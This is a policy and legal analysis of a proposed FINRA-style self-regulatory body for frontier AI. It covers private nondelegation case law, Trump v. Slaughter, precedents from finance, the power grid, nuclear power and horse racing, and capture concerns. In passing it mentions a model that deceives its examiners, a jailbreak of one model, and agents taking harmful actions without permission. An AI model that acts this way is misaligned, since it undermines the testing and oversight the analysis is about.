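The doctrine developed largely from two cases about coal. A 1935 law let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, set maximum working hours for every mine, including those whose owners had opposed the limit. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down, objecting to regulation by "private persons whose interests may be and often are adverse" to those of their competitors.

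Congress then passed a different law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices and a federal commission approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the commission was in charge. Both decisions still stand, and the Court relied on them in 2025.

That was in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about a fund that helps pay for telephone and internet service in underserved areas. Telecommunications companies pay into it every quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the charge using financial projections from a private company. The Court upheld the arrangement. It noted that the FCC appoints the private company's board, approves its budget, tells it how to do its work and can review everything it does from scratch. The company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic". An AI body would be harder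 to defend on this ground, because deciding how much danger to accept from a model is a policy choice.

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) concerns something closer to what an AI body would do. FINRA had accused Alpine, a brokerage, of breaking an earlier order and had begun an expedited process to expel it. The D.C. Circuit concluded that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits, because expulsion could close the business before any government official had considered the case. FINRA could continue its hearing in the meantime. Libertarian Guide's *DC Circuit Finds Some FINRA Authority Violates Private Nondelegation Doctrine* notes that Judge Justin Walker was more receptive to Alpine's challenge than his two colleagues on the panel.

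The ruling was preliminary, so it did not settle whether FINRA's powers are constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025. That month, FINRA changed its rules on pausing certain expulsions, probably in response to the decision.

### The horseracing cases

Congress based the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 on FINRA's statute but left out the SEC's power to change FINRA's rules. The FTC could check only whether the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority's rules were consistent with the Act and with rules already in force. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it could not question the Authority's policy choices.

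The Fifth Circuit struck down this arrangement in November 2022. Congress responded within weeks by giving the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, as the SEC can do with FINRA's rules. The amended rulemaking system was accepted by all three appeals courts that considered it, the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

They disagreed about enforcement. The Authority, working through a contractor, can investigate people, demand their records, search their barns and fine them without asking the FTC first. It can also sue for court orders. The FTC can review a penalty only after it is imposed, and the penalty usually applies during the review. By June 2026 the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings. In one case, investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had forgotten in his trailer.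 The Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months.

The Fifth Circuit held that a review at the end comes too late. It compared the Authority to a group of car enthusiasts who stop speeding drivers and write tickets that the police review later, and reasoned that anyone would say the group was enforcing the speed limit. In December 2025, the Sixth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* because the FTC has the final say on penalties and can make rules about how the Authority investigates. The Fifth Circuit answered that an agency cannot use a rule to change how a statute divides power.

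The Fifth Circuit has the better argument about settlements. Someone who accepts a smaller fine to end a case never gets a hearing before the FTC, so no government official reviews what the Authority did. AI developers would often be in that position, since Thomas wants most disputes to end in a settlement.

The Supreme Court may have to resolve the disagreement. FBT Gibbons reports that by July 2026 the Fifth Circuit had put its ruling on hold, the states that lost in the Sixth Circuit had petitioned the Supreme Court, and the Authority planned to petition too. The Eighth Circuit had sided with the Authority in 2024, but the Supreme Court told it to reconsider after *Consumers' Research*, and it had not yet ruled again.

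The Fifth Circuit expressed no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional, but it listed powers that the SEC has over FINRA and the FTC lacks over the Authority. The SEC can investigate brokers and enforce the rules itself, withdraw FINRA's registration, and remove its directors for cause. The judges also noted that the older decisions upholding FINRA had not dealt with a nondelegation challenge to its enforcement power. FINRA's long survival in court is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an AI version would be constitutional.

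### Frazier's dilemma

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law is more sympathetic to private regulation than Morgan. In the abstract of his paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he accepts that the government lacks the expertise and speed to assess frontier models. He adds that other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than an American agency. He calls this a "serious argument" for giving private experts substantial authority, but an incomplete one, because self-regulation has repeatedly failed and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may not fully acknowledge.

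In an August essay for the Cato Institute, Frazier wrote that a private regulator may use public power without enough accountability if the government supervises it loosely. Close supervision would address this constitutional problem, he wrote, but would bring back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

He proposes dividing the work among several private bodies that would develop tests, examine models and audit companies, each supervised by an agency that already knows the field. CISA could supervise one for cyber risks, and the Department of Health and Human Services one for biological risks. CAISI would define which models were covered and set a minimum standard for the tests. A federal agency would either make any decision to punish a company, make it disclose information or suspend a model, or promptly and independently review the decision before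 it took effect.

Keeping coercive power with the government is the best part of this plan, since it would probably satisfy even the Fifth Circuit. Splitting the testing among several bodies is less convincing. The same model can write malware and help with a biological weapon, so its developer would have to deal with at least two bodies. It is also unclear which agency would be responsible for a model that deceives its examiners. A single testing body could send its findings to different agencies and get much the same legal protection.

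### Three versions of an AI body

| Version | Who has the final say on a release | Most relevant rulings | Legal risk | Independence from the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The developer | *Consumers' Research*, if an agency uses the results as advice | Low | High, but the body cannot stop a release |
| Binding rules that an agency must approve and may amend | The agency | *Sunshine Anthracite*, the horseracing cases | Low for rules, higher for enforcement | Limited, because the agency can overrule the body |
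| Private last word on release | The private body | *Carter Coal*, *Alpine* | High | High, if the law survives |

#### Voluntary testing

Voluntary testing is the constitutionally safest version because it gives the body no government power. A developer can ignore a bad result, and an agency can treat the result as advice. Joseph Hoefer called the step to compulsory participation "the constitutional hinge" in the Washington Examiner.

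An arrangement could become coercive even if no law required membership. If federal agencies automatically refused to buy any model that failed the body's tests, the body would in effect decide who could sell AI to the government. Agencies could reduce this risk by considering the test results but making their own decisions.

#### Binding rules under an agency

The safer of the two compulsory versions has an agency that must approve the body's rules and may amend them. The power to amend matters because the Fifth Circuit struck down the first racing law for lacking it. Thomas accepts that the agency must approve every rule, but he is warier about letting it edit them. The horseracing rulings suggest that Congress should still include the power to amend, even if the agency seldom uses it.

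Approval can be quick. In *Consumers' Research*, the FCC's rules treated the quarterly charge as approved if the FCC did nothing for 14 days. Congress could try a similar deadline for updated AI benchmarks, but it would be riskier for an important policy, such as the score at which a model fails, because a court might want evidence that an official had considered the policy.

For enforcement to satisfy the Fifth Circuit, the agency would probably have to authorize demands for records and approve penalties before they took effect. The Sixth Circuit would accept a review afterwards, but a developer could choose to sue in Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit. Large fines might also require a jury trial, because the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that defendants have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. It is unclear how far this applies to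 a private regulator, but the supervisor could avoid the question by suing for large fines in federal court.

#### A private last word on release

A private body with final authority over releases would be the most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. The developer of a blocked model would cite *Alpine* to argue that a private organization had shut it out of a market before the government reviewed the merits. The body could reply that expulsion ends a brokerage's whole business, whereas a failed test delays one product. That is a real difference, but a delay of a few months could use up much of a frontier model's commercial life.

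Thomas's plan comes close to this version in one respect, because the body could keep a model off the market until it passed. The developer would have to appeal to the body's own board before going to the supervisor. Even if the supervisor eventually reversed the decision, the body would have controlled the release until then. Thomas does let the supervisor enforce the rules alongside the body, partly because he recognizes that exclusive private enforcement would raise nondelegation problems.

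The body's finding could instead be a recommendation that became binding only if the supervisor approved it. If a launch were planned for October 31, the body might have to report by October 20 and the supervisor might have to decide by October 30. The supervisor would need enough experts to judge the evidence in those ten days, because a court might not accept an approval given without real review.

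Letting industry governors vote on individual models creates a second danger. In *Carter Coal*, the Supreme Court condemned regulation by competitors. Horse owners and trainers made a similar complaint about the Authority, but the Fifth Circuit rejected it because the racing law has conflict-of-interest rules that keep many people with a stake in the industry off the board. An AI body whose members elected industry governors would have a weaker defense. It could reduce the risk by letting only independent governors decide whether a company's model had passed.

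### Slaughter and the independence of a private board

Thomas argues that a private board could restore some of the independence that federal agencies lost in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Congress had allowed a president to dismiss the FTC's five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional. It reasoned that officials who use the president's executive power must answer to him, so he can dismiss them at will.

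The decision overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the main precedent for independent agencies. The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve is different because of the long history of central banking. An AI regulator could not claim a comparable history. The same day, the Court ruled narrowly in *Trump v. Cook* that the administration had failed to let a Fed official argue her case when Trump fired her for cause (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

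*Slaughter* was about a federal agency, not a private board. Thomas describes such a board as "beyond presidential removal power", and he is probably right if it remains private under *Lebron*. But the president could dismiss the head of the agency supervising the board, and the nondelegation doctrine requires that agency to control the board's most important decisions.

Suppose the body passed a model from a company that was quarreling with the White House. The president could tell the supervisor to reverse the decision and dismiss an official who refused. The model would stay off the market, even though the body's governors kept their seats. The president could also have the supervisor reverse a decision to fail a model from a company he favored. Giving the supervisor more control therefore makes the body less vulnerable to a constitutional challenge but also less independent of the president.

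The conflict is not quite total, because courts care more about some kinds of control than others. The Fifth Circuit accepted the Authority's rulemaking even though the FTC neither appoints its board nor approves its budget. The FTC's final say over the rules mattered more. An AI body could therefore choose its own governors and manage its own money while the supervisor controlled its rules and penalties. Thomas would let the supervisor approve the budget and veto new governors, which gives up part of this freedom.

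But he would protect governors too much from removal, by letting only the board remove them. The racing law has a similar rule, which the Fifth Circuit contrasted with the SEC's power to remove FINRA's directors for cause. Letting the supervisor remove a governor for serious misconduct, after a hearing, would make the AI body easier to defend. The body would lose little independence if the statute defined misconduct narrowly. Letting the supervisor appoint most of the governors would be a mistake, because the body might then count as part of the government, and under *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss them.

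Promising that the AI body would be independent could cause problems in court. The Washington Legal Foundation warned that FINRA's structure gives Congress a "roadmap to evade" *Slaughter* by replacing agencies with nonprofits. A developer challenging the AI body could quote Thomas's article as evidence that the body's supporters intended to evade *Slaughter* this way.

A private board would still make political interference slower and easier to see. Its staff could record test results without fearing that the president would fire them, and Thomas would require the supervisor to justify any rule change with reasons a court could review. Congress could require the same for decisions about individual models. Such a body could have published its own assessment of the jailbreak before the government acted against Fable 5 in June, but it could not have stopped the Commerce Department from imposing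 export controls.

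## How self-regulation has worked in finance and other industries

In the 2026 debate over AI, supporters and critics of self-regulation both pointed to finance. Gruver (2026), a retired Goldman Sachs partner, makes the favorable case in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*. He credits President Franklin Roosevelt with resisting calls to nationalize the banks and letting the securities industry police itself under the SEC. He thinks this is why American capital markets flourished while Europe's struggled under government mandates. The comparison is weak evidence, because American markets had other advantages, such as a single currency, large private pension funds and a powerful government regulator in the SEC.

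In September 2025 the Washington Examiner published a case for abolishing FINRA and other self-regulatory organizations, which it called an "administrative state inside the administrative state". A year later it published Joseph Hoefer's defense of the model for AI. Hoefer noted that a district court had rejected Alpine Securities' broader challenge to FINRA in April 2026. He argues mainly about who should hold power and offers little evidence on how well FINRA protects investors.

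### The price-fixing scandal at NASD

In the early 1990s, FINRA's predecessor, NASD, owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded there. These dealers, known as market makers, offered to buy a stock at one price and sell it at a higher one, and they kept the difference. They quoted prices in eighths of a dollar.

On August 8, 1996, the SEC reported that market makers quoted many stocks only in even eighths, such as $20 1/4 and $20 1/2 but never $20 3/8. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when competition might have narrowed it to 12.5 cents. At the wider gap, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose an extra $125. Market makers sometimes harassed or refused to trade with dealers who broke the convention. Some also told each other about their customers' orders, reported trades late or failed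 to honor the prices they had quoted.

NASD knew of facts pointing to the pricing convention by 1990 but did not investigate properly. The SEC criticized it for concentrating enforcement on traders who used Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders, often at the market makers' expense, while being lax about the market makers' own violations. An industry regulator can therefore bring many cases and impose many fines while still protecting its most influential members.

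The market makers did not need a secret deal, and the Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all of them. The SEC's findings were consistent with that. Two outsiders, the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz, exposed the pattern in 1994 when they noticed from price records that odd-eighth quotes were missing for many leading stocks. Anyone with the data could have done the same. Few outsiders could check an AI regulator in this way, because the important evidence would be in unreleased models and confidential test results.

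The SEC was also slow to act. In 1963, when these markets were much less automated, a study by its own staff described dealers failing to honor quotes and sharing customer information. Congress strengthened the SEC's authority over self-regulatory organizations in 1975, but some of the same abuses were still common two decades later.

NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC censured it and imposed 14 undertakings, including professional hearing officers for disciplinary cases and an independent consultant to report on compliance, according to the SEC (1996). NASD also committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and staff. It put regulation and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries and gave people from outside the industry a majority on its main board.

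The effect of the outside majority is hard to isolate because more money, more staff and the new structure came at the same time. An AI body that copied only the board would leave out changes that may have mattered more.

### FINRA's request for an industry majority

FINRA's November 2026 request would undo part of that settlement. It requires SEC decisions on both a change to FINRA's bylaws and a separate application for relief from the 1996 undertaking about the board and its committees, Bureaucracy Times reports. The SEC issued its notice of the bylaw change on November 10 and took comments until December 4. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* showed no decision in late November. If the comment period was the usual 21 days, the first legal deadline for a decision would fall around December 28, though the SEC could extend it.

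FINRA argues that the board's composition matters less than it did in 1996 because its professional staff now control enforcement decisions, member firms take no part in its adjudications, and the SEC supervises everything. This argument is reasonable for individual cases but less persuasive for the organization's priorities, because the board decides what rules to propose and how much to spend.

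The committees may matter even more than the board. FINRA wants to allow industry majorities on its finance, regulatory policy and nominating committees. The nominating committee proposes the public governors, so the industry would have the leading role in choosing the people who are supposed to check it. An AI statute would have the same weakness if it guaranteed independent governors a majority on the board but set no rules for committees.

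In the same month, the SEC moved in the opposite direction by proposing to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that lets regulators follow orders and trades across American markets. FINRA and the exchanges run it together. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the proposal would transfer the database from 29 exchanges and associations to the SEC, and that Congress would pay for it instead of the industry. Comments are due by January 25, 2027.

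An AI supervisor might want a similar option to take over the private body's testing tools and records, along with a budget to run them.

### Repeat offenders among financial advisers

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) examined the records of about 1.2 million financial advisers registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015, using FINRA's public database, BrokerCheck. The database has 23 categories of disclosure, but the paper counted only six as misconduct because a complaint does not prove wrongdoing. The six included criminal and regulatory offenses and disputes that ended in the customer's favor.

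About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The median settlement with a customer was $40,000, but a few very large ones raised the mean to $550,000. In the version of their paper published in 2019, Egan and colleagues describe about a third of the advisers with misconduct records as repeat offenders.

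About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs afterward, but 44 percent of those found new ones in the industry within a year, typically at firms that already employed more advisers with misconduct records. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer had such a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

The results are embarrassing for FINRA, which had all these records and the power to bar people from the industry. But they do not show that a government agency would have done better. Egan and colleagues found the same patterns among advisers registered with the SEC, although that comparison is imperfect because about 84 percent of those advisers were also registered with FINRA. A high rate of recorded misconduct can also mean that a regulator is good at catching people.

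A system that catches offenders late and compensates their customers can work tolerably for brokers, because most of the harm is financial. It would work poorly for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. FINRA deserves credit for publishing the data that made the study possible. Google wanted its proposed regulator's audit reports to stay confidential, which would prevent anyone from studying AI developers in this way.

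### Madoff and Stanford

Critics of FINRA often cite Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud collapsed in December 2008. His customers' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. Madoff was a former chairman of Nasdaq. NASD, and later FINRA, had regularly examined his brokerage.

FINRA said in its defense that Madoff ran the fraud through his investment advisory business, which it had no authority to examine. That is a fair point, although the advisory business was part of the same firm as the brokerage FINRA oversaw. The SEC did have authority over advisers, but it also missed the fraud. Its inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and never carried out a competent investigation. The case is therefore a better argument against leaving gaps between regulators than against self-regulation.

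Allen Stanford used his American brokerage to sell about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. A committee of FINRA's board found that at least five sources had warned its staff about the certificates between 2003 and 2005. FINRA did not stop the sales, partly because staff were unsure whether the certificates counted as securities under its rules.

A regulator for AI could easily have the same problem. If its staff heard that a developer was running an untested model internally, but the statute covered only models released to the public, they might conclude, as FINRA's staff did, that the problem was someone else's responsibility. Letting them pass the warning to an agency with wider powers would be a simple precaution.

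### The power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes standards for the power grid, began as a voluntary body. Utilities created it in 1968, three years after a blackout across the Northeast. Their systems are connected, so a fault at one company can cut off power to its neighbors' customers. This gave all of them a good reason to follow common standards, and for decades the arrangement seemed to work.

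On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees while a software fault had disabled the local utility's alarms. The failure spread and cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had violated several of NERC's standards, but NERC had no power to fine them. The shared risk of a blackout had not been enough to make every company pay to trim its trees.

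In 2005, Congress let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission choose an organization to write and enforce compulsory standards, and the commission chose NERC. The standards became binding in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Independent trustees now govern NERC. Electricity customers indirectly pay for it through charges on the companies that supply them, much like Thomas's proposed levy on computing.

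In the two decades after the 2003 blackout, the United States had no other uncontrolled blackout on that scale. That is encouraging, but such blackouts are so rare that luck may explain part of it, and utilities also bought better monitoring equipment.

NERC has been slow to respond to known dangers. After cold weather shut down power plants in Texas in February 2011, staff from NERC and the commission recommended that owners prepare their plants for winter, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance. In 2021, a winter storm cut power to more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. NERC's first mandatory cold-weather rules took effect in April 2023. Industry representatives vote on NERC's standards, and approval requires two-thirds support, so companies that would have to pay for a rule can delay it.

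NERC was a voluntary body for almost 40 years, and that changed only after a disaster. Membership became compulsory for brokers after 45 years, so Hassabis's hope of a quick change to compulsory AI tests looks optimistic. A statute could prevent a similar delay by setting in advance the date when tests become compulsory.

### Nuclear power

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the best example of successful self-regulation. The American nuclear industry founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

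INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years. They interview workers, watch them operate the plant and give it an overall grade. The grades are not public, but the industry's chief executives learn how their grades compare. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs. INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor, but an executive with a badly run plant has to face peers who think it endangers their own businesses.

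A serious accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public against every reactor and lead the government to close similar plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner in the country must also contribute if damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor.

Safety and performance improved. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 percent in the early 2000s. INPO was only partly responsible, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and later mergers put many plants under more experienced operators.

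INPO's influence also depended on the NRC's willingness to shut reactors. In the 1980s, INPO repeatedly told the owner of Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania that the plant was badly run, but little changed. In March 1987, the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticized the owner's recovery plan, and the company's top executives left.

INPO and the NRC missed problems even when both inspected a plant. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had grown for years while both organizations inspected the plant.

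### Horse racing

Horse racing is a more recent test of self-regulation, with results that are easier to measure. About 30 horses died at the Santa Anita track in California in the first half of 2019. The next year, federal prosecutors charged more than two dozen people in a doping case, and Congress passed the law that empowers the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority. The Authority's safety rules took effect in July 2022 and its anti-doping program in May 2023. Five of its nine directors come from outside the industry.

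The standard measure is the number of horses that die from racing injuries per 1,000 starts. At tracks under the Authority's rules, this rate fell from 1.23 in 2023 to 0.90 in 2024, a drop of 27 percent. At American tracks not under those rules, the rate in 2024 was 1.76, almost twice as high.

The difference is promising but does not prove that the Authority caused it. The national rate had already fallen from 2.00 in 2009 to 1.39 in 2021, before the Authority's rules existed. Tracks outside its control may also have older horses, worse surfaces or less money for veterinarians. Still, the rate gives critics and supporters a common measure to argue about.

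The Authority also differs from the usual picture of an industry policing itself, because its power came from Congress making the rules compulsory rather than from people in racing agreeing to restrain one another.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

The table compares the main conditions in these industries with those for frontier AI in late 2026.

| Body | Would one member's failure hurt the others? | Who has to follow the rules | Agency able to step in | Measure of harm |
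|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASD before 1996 | Only a little | Thousands of firms | SEC, but slow to act | Prices and customer losses |
| NERC | Yes, because the grid is connected | More than a thousand companies | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, since the 2005 law | Power cuts |
| INPO | Yes, through public opinion, regulation and shared liability | A few dozen companies at first | NRC | Unplanned shutdowns and other plant data |
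| Horse racing authority | Partly, through the sport's reputation | Thousands of owners, trainers and others | FTC | Deaths per 1,000 starts |
| FINRA-like AI body | Partly | About five developers at first | No agency with clear power to block releases | No settled measure |

#### Shared risk

AI developers have some reason to fear one another's accidents. After Mythos and the problem with Fable 5, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 as well, so concern about one company's models led to restrictions on another's. A catastrophe would probably bring much stricter rules for every developer. But a smaller failure can help a company's rivals. The export controls in June applied only to Anthropic, and customers who lost access to Fable 5 could switch to another company's model.

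In the early years of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), most nuclear companies were local monopolies, so they could share engineers and safety information without losing customers. Regulators also usually let them recover their costs through electricity prices. AI developers, however, compete for the same customers, and an engineer who inspects a rival's model might learn something valuable. An AI body could copy INPO's inspections, but it would need to rely more on its own staff and less on engineers from other companies.

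#### Few members

A small membership makes peer pressure more effective, because five chief executives can know a lot about one another's safety records, but it also makes the regulator easier for them to control. In the Washington Examiner, Hoefer contrasts FINRA's more than 3,200 firms with a "handful of labs" and concludes that the members should not decide which companies the rules cover.

NASD had thousands of members, but a much smaller group of market makers had the most influence over the rules that affected them. The number of members is therefore a poor measure of the risk that a few companies will have too much influence over a regulator's rules. It is more useful to ask which companies care most about a particular rule and whether they control the committee that writes it.

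#### A government agency with real power

Frontier AI lacked this condition in 2026, since CAISI had no power to block a release. Peach Bottom and the 2003 blackout show the risk of starting a private body without an agency to back it. NASD's history shows that legal authority is not enough, since the SEC had plenty of it and still took years to act. The supervisor would need staff who regularly check the private body's work, as well as the right to hear appeals.

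#### Agreed measures of harm

AI has no equivalent of horse racing's deaths per 1,000 starts. Test scores measure what a model can do, and a catastrophe may be too rare to count. But the nuclear industry had the same problem with meltdowns, so it counted smaller events, such as unplanned shutdowns, that might reveal a problem early.

An AI body could similarly count confirmed jailbreaks, thefts of model data, and cases in which an agent took a seriously harmful action without permission. Developers would have to use the same definitions and report how much their models were used, because 20 incidents in a million tasks are much less worrying than 20 in a thousand. The body would also have to check for unreported incidents, so that a developer could not improve its record by looking less carefully.

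Congress could also increase the risk that members share by copying part of the Price-Anderson Act. If damage from a frontier model exceeded its developer's insurance, every member would owe a share up to a fixed limit. With five members and a limit of $1 billion each, a disaster at one company could cost the other four up to $4 billion in total, which would give them a financial reason to care whether that company tested its models well.

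## The conflict-of-interest objection

A conflict of interest exists when a person or organization has a duty to serve one party and a reason to favor another. An examiner who owns shares in the company whose model she is testing has a conflict of interest even if she grades the model correctly. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. Anyone can look for conflicts of interest before a regulator opens by asking who pays it and who works for it, but capture appears only in what the regulator does and may take years to prove.

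A conflict of interest does not always lead to capture. Nuclear companies fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and lend it inspectors, yet INPO probably helped make American reactors safer. Officials can also be captured without an obvious conflict, for instance when they hear mostly from an industry and come to see its problems as their own.

Critics of a FINRA-like body for AI mostly argued from conflict to capture. Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

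1. Frontier developers would pay for the body.
2. They would choose some of its governors.
3. They would supply many of its experts.
4. They earn more when they release models sooner.
5. Regulators tend to favor people they depend on for money, appointments or knowledge.
6. The body would therefore tend to pass models it should stop.

The first premise is true of Hassabis's plan, but Bloomberg's report, carried by Claims Journal (2026), left unclear how the Treasury plan would be funded. Anthropic's revenue illustrates the fourth premise. Its run-rate revenue in February was $14 billion, or about $1.2 billion a month. If a new model would raise that by 10 percent, a month's delay would cost the company about $117 million in sales.

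No proposal defines a failing score, so borderline results would be common. Even without corruption, a slight bias toward the developers would decide many of them.

### Who made the objection

Kahn raised this objection in Fortune on July 21, four days after Bloomberg's report. He wrote that self-regulatory bodies can suffer from "at least the appearance" of conflicts of interest, and most of his evidence concerned FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts has repeatedly accused FINRA of siding with the brokerages that fund it. Whistleblowers have said that it does little about bad brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, has said its fines are so low that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

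FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. SLCG worked from public records, so FINRA may have had reasons SLCG could not see, but that probably does not explain all 13.

Several of these complaints are specifically about leniency toward large firms. This makes them more relevant to AI, because the members of an AI body would be mostly large firms.

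Kahn also quoted two analysts on AI itself. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner called self-regulation "not viable", partly because most technology vendors lack the capacity for it. That argument is stronger against companies checking themselves than against a separate body with its own staff. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, dismissed the essay as a "self-serving roadmap" for companies that wanted to race ahead regardless of the harm they caused. Kahn himself doubted that FINRA was the best model but thought it might be "the closest thing we are going to get" under Trump.

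More critics spoke up in September, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working on their own standards body. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry" (eNCA, *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount*, 2026). Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, complained that AI labs were marking their own homework (Constantin, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, 2026).

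The consumer group Public Citizen had made a similar point to a House committee in December 2025, arguing that Congress had trusted social media companies to regulate themselves and that the results included widespread misinformation and harm to children. Those companies had no private regulator supervised by the government, so the comparison fits a voluntary AI body better than a compulsory one. Sanders's remark also fits a voluntary body better, since an SRO that Congress made compulsory would issue binding rules.

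### The fear of rules that hurt rivals

Other critics expected the large developers to want strict rules, because such rules can burden their competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for their own protection. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

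Gomez has an interest too, since Cohere competes with those labs, but others raised similar concerns. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, accepted that an SRO could be one part of AI regulation but warned against creating a lasting system that favors "a few incumbent players" over the public. In the Washington Examiner, Hoefer wanted any compulsory body to expire after five years, partly so that it would have to prove it had not become a cartel.

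Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so compliance costs would not keep anyone out. That may be true, but a rule can exclude a competitor even if it costs little to follow.

The fear of lenient rules and the fear of strict ones can both be right, because a regulator writes many rules. They contradict each other only for a rule that burdens every developer equally. Developers that sell access to their models over the internet can withdraw them at any time, so they could already comply with a rule that every developer must be able to switch off a released model. That rule would ban open-weight models. The same developers could also set the failing score on cyber tests so high that none of their own models ever reached it. The regulator would then be strict with outsiders and lenient with its members, much as NASD pursued small-order traders and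 went easy on market makers.

A simple precaution would be to require the body to name, with each proposed rule, the members that would have to change their practices. The supervisor should ask whom a rule is meant to serve if no member would have to change anything.

### Hassabis's own position

When Hassabis published his essay, he ran one of the laboratories that the body would judge. He later gave up that job but stayed with Google.

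Slower releases might also have suited Google that month, because a company whose own model is late loses less than its rivals do from a rule that makes everyone wait. Google had announced its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in May but had still not released it. Kahn noted a Bloomberg report that Google had delayed the release because the model was not good enough on some coding tests.

There is no evidence that this motivated Hassabis, who had been briefing officials for months. His plan would also have constrained Google, because it called for a board with an independent majority and, eventually, compulsory tests. Levy's charge of self-interest fits the voluntary first stage better than the rest of the plan, because that stage would have placed little burden on Google.

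DeepMind has sometimes sought outside advice voluntarily. According to Gadinis, it consulted more than 30 experts before releasing AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, and their advice shaped the release. But DeepMind was free to ignore them, as it would not be with a regulator.

A proposal can be good even if its author stands to gain from it. Hassabis's conflict of interest matters more in the next step, when somebody has to write the body's rules and choose its first governors. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the design cannot be left to "the parties with the most to gain from it". They want a small coalition, including a defense research institution, a civil-society group and measurement specialists, to work on it with the companies and the government. Hassabis could usefully advise such a group on tests, but he should have no part in choosing the governors.

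### Thomas's nomination rule

The usual reply to the second premise is that independent governors would outnumber industry governors. Thomas, however, would fill an independent seat only with a candidate who had majority support in each group.

Suppose a board has five industry seats and seven independent ones, and an independent governor retires. The nominating committee proposes a former prosecutor with a reputation for being hard on technology companies. All six remaining independent governors and two of the industry governors vote for her. She gets eight of the 11 votes but loses because the other three industry governors vote no.

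The table gives the count for that board and for one with FINRA's numbers, as Thomas gives them.

| | 5 industry and 7 independent seats | 10 industry and 12 independent seats |
|---|---|---|
| Independent governors voting when one seat is empty | 6 | 11 |
| Votes a candidate needs | 3 industry and 4 independent | 6 industry and 6 independent |
| Industry votes that can block a candidate | 3 | 5 |
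| Most votes a blocked candidate could have | 8 of 11 (73 percent) | 16 of 21 (76 percent) |

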